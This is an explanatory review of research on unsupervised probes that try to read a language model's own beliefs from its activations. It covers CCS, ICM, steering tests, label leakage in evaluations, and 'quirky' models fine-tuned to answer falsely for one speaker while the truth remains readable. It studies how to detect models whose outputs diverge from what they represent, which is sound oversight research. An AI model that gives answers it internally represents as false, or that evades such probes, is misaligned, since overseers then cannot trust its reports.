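The table gives invented probabilities from the paper.

| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

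Both numbers are needed. The last case has the lowest CI in the table, although the probe's outputs for the pair are inconsistent. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect PC of 0 but a CI of 0.5. The first two cases score almost the same, so the test does not resolve the sign ambiguity.

A probe can also pass by detecting the word "not". Suppose it favours "Yes" after statements without "not" and "No" after statements with it. If the two statements in a pair differ only in that word, PC and CI are both zero. Only an accuracy check can catch this. In the dataset of negated pairs, "not" appears in 47.5% of the safe statements and 52.8% of the harmful ones, so such a probe would be about 53% accurate.

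As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed PC by 0.274 on average and CI by 0.322, whereas the scores should have stayed similar if the probes reacted only to an extra word. PC and CI differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between the negated pairs and a dataset that also included reworded pairs. The probes therefore depended on the word "not" itself and worked about equally well when the contradiction took another form.

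The result applies only to layers where accuracy was at least 62.5%, because Sadiekh and colleagues analysed no others. Selecting those layers requires labels. Across the negated and mixed datasets, 52% of the layers in the larger models met this standard, compared with 19% in the smaller ones. Even among layers of the larger models with at least 75% accuracy, the median CI was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe that never favours either answer. The statements also mix truth with social approval. A probe that accepts "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and rejects "Women are too emotional to lead" may be measuring either truth or social approval.

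### Intervening on the direction

All the checks so far measure correlation. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs, then see whether its output changes as expected. But the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best one for steering with it.

Suppose the activations of true statements are higher than those of false statements by (2, 1) on average. Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The best linear probe divides each difference by that entry's variance, which gives weights of (0.5, 1), so the second entry gets more weight because it is less noisy. But turning a typical false activation into a typical true one requires adding (2, 1), which changes the first entry more.

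Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the group averages, Σ is the covariance within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. A larger λ reduces the influence of the covariance. In the example, the ratio of the first weight to the second is 0.5 at λ = 0, about 1.1 at λ = 2.5, and close to 2 when λ is very large.

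They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on TruthfulQA and on Yelp reviews, and measured how strongly each direction shifted the model towards true answers or positive words. Applying a direction more strongly has a larger effect on all the model's predictions, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

Detection was best near the covariance-adjusted end in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was best closer to the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker tried ten layers per model, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations.

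Steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference for truthfulness, but 99–111% for sentiment. A direction between the two worked even better for sentiment, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found the wrong feature. A fairer test of an unsupervised probe would sort the activations by the probe's own answers, take the difference between the two groups' averages, and steer with that difference. This method is untested for CCS, since Sadeghi and Becker fitted all their directions with labels.

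Even a strong steering effect needs a control. In another experiment, researchers steered the models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. On errors where the model's answers varied between attempts, this raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points, so part of the increase would have occurred with any direction. A large effect shows only that the direction influences the output. Steering along a direction for an expert's opinion could also make a model's answers more accurate if the expert were usually right.

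### Where labels return unnoticed

Published evaluations of unsupervised probes often use labels in ways that raise the score. The effect of choosing the better sign is easy to calculate for a probe that guesses. If it answers n questions independently at random, its accuracy A averages ½ with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Taking the better sign gives ½ + |A − ½|. For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the expected gain is:

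0.8 × 1/(2√n) = 0.4/√n

This is the advantage of 2 points mentioned earlier for 400 test questions. For 20 questions, it is 9 points.

The gain from choosing the sign can be much larger for a real probe, because its answers are not independent. A random direction may follow some feature that partly matches truth. If it scores 65%, the opposite direction scores 35%, and choosing the better sign gives 65% either way. Without this choice, random probes would average 50%, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. Fry and colleagues' random probes averaged 63.9%, so nearly 14 points must have come from choosing the sign. The floor should therefore include the same choice of sign as the probe under test.

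Choosing the best layer adds to the measured gain, as in Vicidomini's test with swapped labels. Wen and colleagues used Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses with 933 test examples. On a test set of that size, independent random guessing at ten layers would average about 53% accuracy at the best layer. CCS scored 53.0% on Alpaca, so it may have found nothing useful on this task. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which lowers the accuracy expected from guessing, but the models have far more than ten layers, which raises it.

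The table lists further choices that can involve labels, with alternatives that avoid or limit them.

| Choice | How labels enter | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Report the more accurate of two options | Fix it with a few known answers and keep it |
| Layer | Pick the most accurate layer | Choose a depth in advance, or use the training loss |
| Prompt | Pick the wording on which the model answers best | Average over all the wordings |
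| Balance | Select equal numbers of each answer | Accept the natural proportions, and test several |

The last row matters because a researcher cannot balance a set of questions whose answers nobody knows. Canavan and colleagues withheld the proportion of correct answers from their methods during training, but they chose the direction's sign by AUROC.

Without known answers, one can still measure the spread over seeds, compare the probe with distractors visible in the text, calculate PC and CI, and steer the model along the recovered direction. Accuracy, the ceiling and ordinary transfer tests need known answers, so they can only come from a substitute task that has them.

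### Stress tests on less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues built such substitute tasks to resemble the conditions in which people would most want unsupervised methods. They tested CCS, CRC-TPC and methods that ask the model for its answer, including bootstrapped prompting, which asks again with the model's earlier answers in the prompt as examples. They also tested the probe fitted with labels on easy number comparisons.

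The table shows how three distractors added to GSM8K problems changed most methods' accuracy, compared with the unmodified problems. Each distractor applied to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Feature | Change | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt states a professor's answer, which matches one solution | More than 10 points lower |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Within 5 points |
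| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's opinion does the most harm because it is the most prominent of the three to the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure prominence separately. One could measure it by comparing the variance of the activation differences along a labelled direction for each feature.

When the prompt asked about factual correctness on LIAR, even prompting the model directly gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness, so the failure is not limited to probes.

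When the prompt asked whether a comment from Civil Comments was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

#### Unbalanced training data

In another test, the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set ranged from 0% to 100%. If the solutions are all correct or all incorrect, truth coincides with the answer word, so subtracting the two group means should remove both.

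CCS and CRC-TPC did become much worse with only correct solutions, but with only incorrect ones they performed as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones in how plausible they look. Some contain an obvious mistake while others seem right until the last step, so a scale from "looks wrong" to "looks right" could remain after the subtraction. One could test this by checking whether the probe's scores on incorrect solutions correlate with the probability the model assigns to each being correct.

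On the command sequences, CCS reached an AUROC of 0.75 on Llama 3.1 8B with balanced training data, and it often did worse when the data contained few or no malicious examples. Canavan and colleagues suspect that length is one of the distractors here. A probe that tracked length would score close to chance, because safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths.

One possible remedy is to ask the model for rough labels on the training data, then resample until the two answers are about equally common. Canavan and colleagues mention this but did not test it, and a distractor that skewed the rough labels would also skew the resampling.

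#### Questions with no right answer

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measure this with relative confidence. Let G be the scores on mathematics and P the scores on politics:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

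The denominator is the total variance of an equal mixture of the two sets of scores, whose averages are μ_G and μ_P. Suppose half the mathematics scores are 3 and half are −3, so that Var(G) is 9. If every opinion scores 0, the relative confidence is 4.5/4.5 = 1. If the opinions are also split evenly between 3 and −3, the relative confidence is 4.5/9 = 0.5. If the probe instead only separates the two subjects, with averages of 3 and −3 and a variance of 1 in each, the relative confidence is 0.5/10 = 0.05.

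Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none that lacked labels for this task reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, which a researcher who looked only at the mathematics score would not have noticed.

Canavan and colleagues warn about this kind of silent failure. Their tests cover only part of the problem, because they leave out methods that fine-tune the model and models that deliberately interfere with the probe. The tests also mix arithmetic with politics, which is somewhat artificial.

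### Combining several probes, and adding easy labels

If the most prominent direction does not track truth, one of the next few may. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components, and set the weights in two ways.

Consensus weighting needs no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, reversing the sign of any that agrees with the current combination on half or fewer of the training examples. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out. But if most of them partly follow the same distractor, the combination will probably follow it too.

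The other way weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy statements about numbers. The weight is proportional to e^((a − 0.5)/0.1), where a is the AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. This should suppress distractors that are unrelated to truth on the easy task. A simpler way to combine the two kinds of data is to train one probe on the CCS loss for the hard task plus an ordinary labelled loss for the easy one.

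These combinations sometimes did better than single probes, as the principal components did on LIAR, but none did so reliably. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, the version weighted by easy labels was worse than the best methods at distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions. Rescaling all the probes to have equal variance, so that a few high-variance ones would not dominate, lowered accuracy on the problems that included the professor's opinion.

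### Labelling data through the model's predictions

A newer approach avoids reading activations altogether. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), by Wen and colleagues, looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It gives each set of labels a score:

U = α·P − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each example's label when all the other labelled examples are in the prompt. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true". Without this term, giving every example the same label can score well.

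ICM starts from about eight examples with random labels. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label the model finds more probable in light of the current ones.
2. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest U.
3. Keep the new set if U has risen. If it has fallen, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and over time.

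Step 2 is necessary because contradictions have little effect on U. P is about −0.4 if four labels each have a probability of 0.9, and about −2.0 if each has 0.6. With α at its usual starting value of 50, this difference changes U by about 81 points, while a single contradiction lowers U by only one or two.

Researchers can then use the labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them. The table compares the accuracy of models fine-tuned on these labels, models fine-tuned on external labels, and CCS.

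| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (individual human judgements) |

ICM leads by 10 to 28 points, even though CCS was scored with its best layer and sign. But CCS fits a few thousand weights without changing the model, whereas ICM uses the model's ability to learn from examples and then changes the model. ICM also largely avoids the sign problem because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned.

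ICM still depends on how prominent the concept is in the model. Wen and colleagues used it to judge which of two poems was better, where the intended answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The model was not given this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. When the concept was available to the model, ICM could be more accurate than people. It was about 80% accurate at predicting which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators.

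Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods come close to these results (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, 2026). They took the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones, and measured how much of it each method closed. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of this gap, probably because they make the task and its format clear. Bootstrapped prompting, with contradictions removed after each round, closed 83–100%.

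They also found that the TruthfulQA result depends partly on hidden labels. For this dataset, Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to define consistency: two responses to a question must get the same label if both are true or both are false. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not a capital, and its incorrect responses include London, Rome and Moscow. If one of them is labelled false, the others must be too. The 90.9% may therefore be too high. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule for comparison, so their TruthfulQA figures have the same flaw.

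Researchers had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct answers to check against, a user would not know when to stop. ICM is also slow, because each new label requires predicting all the existing ones again. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 processors, while bootstrapped prompting labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

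The simple methods also have limits. When the training set grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that large training runs teach the model something new as well as bringing out what it already represents.

Canavan and colleagues also built a probe on activations based on ICM's idea of mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS. This suggests that ICM's advantage over CCS comes less from its objective than from labelling and learning through the whole model. They stress-tested only bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute, so it is unknown whether ICM's advantage would survive a strong distractor.

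## The model's own knowledge or a simulated speaker's

Removing every distractor would still leave a harder problem, which is that a probe might find what a character, an author or most people believe instead of what the model itself can work out. Laurito and colleagues call this simulated knowledge. A language model learns to continue text by many different writers, and representing these beliefs would help it do so.

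Contrast pairs don't distinguish the model's own knowledge from a simulated speaker's, because anyone who thinks a statement is true also thinks its opposite is false. The table gives invented probabilities of "yes" that a model might represent for three believers. The remaining probability in each case is for "no".

| Question | Model's best estimate | Popular belief | An astrologer in a novel |
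|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Do people use only 10% of their brains? | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Do star signs determine character? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average CCS loss | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Unlike the word "Banana", popular beliefs mostly match the truth. A probe that detected popular belief would be wrong only about popular misconceptions, so it could pass the usual checks of accuracy, transfer and reversed wording.

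### The same questions under three prompts

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised probes depend on how the prompt frames a question. They used activations from Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. A "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A "professor" prompt attributed the responses to a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions. TruthfulQA's creators wrote this text and had found that it made a model's output more accurate.

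Accuracy was poor with the default prompt and higher with the other two, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. The differences between prompts were less consistent on the two T5 models, and most methods were near chance on T5-11B. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge should not depend on such instructions, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the right prompt.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false claims. They preferred it because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. Their results on TruthfulQA varied too much between probes to support any conclusion. The table shows accuracy on CommonClaim.

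| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC, whole-dataset normalisation | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CRC-TPC, Cluster-Norm | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS, whole-dataset normalisation | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS, Cluster-Norm | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge the model represents, as if the model were simulating a different speaker. The last two rows make this less certain. The labelled probe was equally accurate with all three prompts, so the correct answers were about as easy to read from the activations with each. The model's own answers were also less accurate with the professor prompt than with the default one. A prompt that made the model simulate a better-informed speaker should have improved its answers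 too, although the instruction to reply "I have no comment" may have interfered.

A simpler explanation is that the instructions made truth more prominent relative to other features. The literal prompt mentions no character, yet it raised CRC-TPC's accuracy by the same 13 points. One could test the two explanations by examining the default-prompt probe's mistakes. If they were mostly popular misconceptions, the probe would be detecting what people believe. If they were spread evenly over all kinds of claims, it would more likely be a weak truth probe.

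### Why clustering cannot separate speakers

Cluster-Norm changed no score in the table by more than one point. It removes features that divide the pairs into groups, but each set of probes used only one prompt, so Professor Smith appeared in either all of a set's pairs or none of them. The clusters therefore could not separate pairs that mentioned him from pairs that didn't.

Mixing the prompts would not solve the problem, because a speaker's belief varies from question to question just as truth does. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and the second is 2 if the speaker would agree with the text and −2 otherwise.

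| Correct answer | Speaker's answer | Activation with "Yes" | Activation with "No" | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Yes | No | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, −4) |
| No | Yes | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | (0, 0) | (−2, 4) |
| No | No | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (−2, −4) |

Every pair has the same average, so no clustering algorithm could separate them. CRC-TPC would then choose the speaker's belief, because its variance in the differences is 16, compared with 4 for truth. Cluster-Norm averages the pairs to avoid removing truth, but this protects the speaker's belief in the same way. Alice's stated opinion about a film was an easier case because the word for it appeared in both members of the pair and so remained in the average.

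Even if the clusters matched the speaker's belief, centring within them would also remove much of the truth signal, because a sensible speaker is usually right.

### Directions that change without a speaker

A probe can depend on the prompt even when no character is involved. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi fitted labelled probes to four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?"

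On Llama 3.1 8B, the truth directions for the two prompts had little in common in the early and middle layers, and were almost at right angles for simple facts. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so the main difference came from whether the prompt asked the model to evaluate a statement or only presented it. The prompts also ended in different tokens, but the results were consistent in a control where both ended in a full stop.

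The instruction also affected how well a probe transferred to other tasks. A probe fitted to sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual tasks without the instruction and 1.0 with it. A probe fitted to sums with two operations transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it.

Transfer to harder tasks remained poor. For example, Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe fitted to the five-city statements reached 0.82.

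Truth was readable from about layer 4 for simple statements about cities, but only in much later layers for arithmetic. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe for simple statements ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

A change in a probe's accuracy between prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has switched to another speaker's beliefs. The results also complicate the search for the model's own knowledge, because a single direction may not represent it across tasks. These results come from fairly small models and only from activations at the last token.

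### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Nobody knows what Professor Smith believes about each claim, so the prompt experiments cannot show directly whether a probe follows him. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to give known wrong answers for one speaker. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. This produced 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a simple wrong rule when it mentions Bob. For instance, Bob places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. In addition problems, he accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62.

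The main test imitates a situation in which people can check only easy questions and the model is truthful only on those. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was the AUROC of 0.53, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling was the AUROC of 0.87 of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The table shows how much of this gap four of the probes closed. It also shows results for the unsupervised methods when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's.

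| Probe | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | not tested |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs, with labels | 72% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| CRC-TPC | 54% | 36% |

Probes worked best on the middle layers. In later layers, some followed the model's output instead of the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the first layer where each probe's advantage over chance on Alice's questions was at least 95% of its maximum. Choosing a layer this way requires labels only for questions that people can check.

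CCS and CRC-TPC rarely switched to Bob's answers, which was their one advantage over the labelled probes. Their performance on Alice's easy questions was therefore a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones, but it was fairly low to begin with.

Researchers would want to fit an unsupervised probe on all the questions, because this needs no separate set of easy ones. Doing so made both methods much worse, which is a serious problem for them. This is possibly because mixing Alice's and Bob's questions turns the name into a distractor. If so, Cluster-Norm might help, because the name differs between pairs and appears in both members of each. Laurito and colleagues did not try their method on these models.

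The unsupervised probes were also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt template with a mixture of at least ten on Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS closed fell from 67% to about zero, and CRC-TPC's share fell from 59% to 6%. The best probe trained on labels fell only from 87% to 83%. Putting the varied texts into a standard format that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52% and CRC-TPC to 64%. With this format, CRC-TPC closed 67% of the gap even when fitted on all the questions. This fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking for an evaluation makes truth directions more alike.

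#### Whose correct answer did the probes find?

The quirky models are good evidence that a correct answer can remain readable while a model outputs a false one. But Alice is always right in these experiments, so a probe for what Alice would say gets the same score as a probe for the model's own best estimate. One could separate the two by training the model so that Alice makes mistakes of her own on questions the model can answer, then checking which answers the probe gives when Bob is speaking.

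Mallen and colleagues considered several ways a model might represent its speakers. It might represent each speaker's knowledge only when that speaker is present, which would make the correct answer unreadable in Bob's contexts. It might represent every speaker's knowledge all the time. Their "Chameleon" hypothesis is that the model always represents either the truth or a typical speaker's view, then adjusts its output to suit the current speaker. In that case, a probe might find the typical speaker's view, which could include popular misconceptions.

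They also warn that their results may not carry over to ordinary models. Their fine-tuning involved only two speakers, so the model did not have to fit many others into its activations. They think it implausible that, in most contexts, an ordinary model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows.

The probes can also help detect when a model changes how it answers, without determining which answers are true. Mallen and colleagues recorded each probe's outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 for CCS, 0.91 for CRC-TPC and up to 0.95 for labelled probes. The method would be useful if a model usually told the truth and sometimes switched to another way of answering, but not if it had always followed a speaker whose errors appeared only on questions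 people could not check.

### Could one list the candidates?

Collin Burns, the main developer of CCS, was more optimistic about finding a model's own beliefs. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), he argued that an unsupervised method doesn't depend on human feedback, so there may be no fundamental difference between applying it to a human-level model and to a superhuman one. Farquhar and colleagues discuss his further argument that a model will have only a few features that resemble truth, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge.

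Farquhar and colleagues disagree because language models can represent many features, and other people's beliefs are useful for predicting text. A model trained on the internet would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, as well as superstitions.

The number of candidates may matter less than either side suggests, as long as the candidates disagree on questions people can answer. If such a question splits the remaining candidates evenly, its answer eliminates half of them, so ten of these questions would reduce 1,000 candidates to about one.

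Two candidates could be much harder to tell apart if one is the model's own estimate and the other is what a well-informed person would conclude. Separating them is as hard as separating the direct translator from the human simulator. Questions whose answers become known later, such as forecasts, would still help, but many questions never get such an answer.

Even if a belief is useful for predicting some texts, as Farquhar and colleagues argue in their reply, the model may not represent it in every context, or strongly enough for a probe to find. Mallen and colleagues' doubts about Jennifer Aniston suggest that the list of beliefs it represents for any one prompt could be short, but a short list might also leave out the model's own estimate.

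It is unclear whether larger models make the problem easier. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to be able to simulate other people's beliefs, which would add candidates for a probe to find. In the quirky models, the probes closed more of the gap when the underlying model was more capable. This result slightly favours Burns, but the test covered only two speakers and no models above 12 billion parameters.

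### What consistency can settle

If too many candidates satisfy the negation rule alone, one could require a probe to obey more rules of logic. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed the need for this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, where they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Probes trained on other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. When the training data also included the original facts and negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

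Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that clever prompting alone cannot reveal what a model really thinks, because its response can depend on anything the prompt includes or leaves out. By this argument, the default prompt is one more context, like the professor prompt, rather than a neutral baseline.

Consistency cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth. For example, there are 16 ways to mark "Cats are mammals", "Whales are fish", and the two statements that join them with "and" and "or" as true or false. Only four of these are consistent, because the marks for the two basic statements determine the marks for the combined ones. The correct marking is one of these four, and consistency does not favour it over the other three.

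There are 2ⁿ consistent ways to mark n logically unrelated basic statements true or false, and adding statements that combine them never reduces that number. If the basic statements are logically related, some combinations are inconsistent, but those that remain can still include the beliefs of someone who is coherent but wrong about the facts.

Checking for consistency still helps rule out some distractors. A probe that detects the word "Banana" would label a combined statement by its last word, and that label may not fit the labels of the statement's parts. Farquhar and colleagues also expect future methods with richer constraints to avoid such trivial features. Requiring strict logical consistency might also exclude some simulated people, since real people often contradict themselves. It would not exclude a careful expert with one false premise, or the narrator of a coherent fictional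 world.

### Constraints beyond consistency

Hänni, Laurito and colleagues build a more general framework from CCS in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*. For truth, the shape could be the whole pattern of relations among statements, of which negation is only one part. A richer pattern could help distinguish truth from unrelated concepts. But a coherent false belief has the same logical shape as a true one, so the pattern would need to include something besides logic to tell them apart.

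Mallen and colleagues suggest several other properties that a search for truth could use. One is that truth should not depend on how a statement is worded or on anyone's preferences. This would rule out a probe for writing style, but a speaker's belief also stays the same when a statement is reworded. Another is that truth should agree with human judgement where people are confident. This would rule out the astrologer in the novel, but not a simulation of a well-informed person.

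They also propose that a representation of truth should be useful, either for the model's own predictions or for other tasks. This criterion could better distinguish the model's own knowledge from a simulated speaker's. An astrologer's beliefs help a model predict what the astrologer will write, but not where a planet will appear in the sky. One could steer the model along each candidate direction and see which one changes its predictions of observations, whoever is speaking. Popular belief would affect many predictions too, because most text is by people who share it. The test would therefore need texts that record what happened, such as instrument readings, rather than what someone thought.
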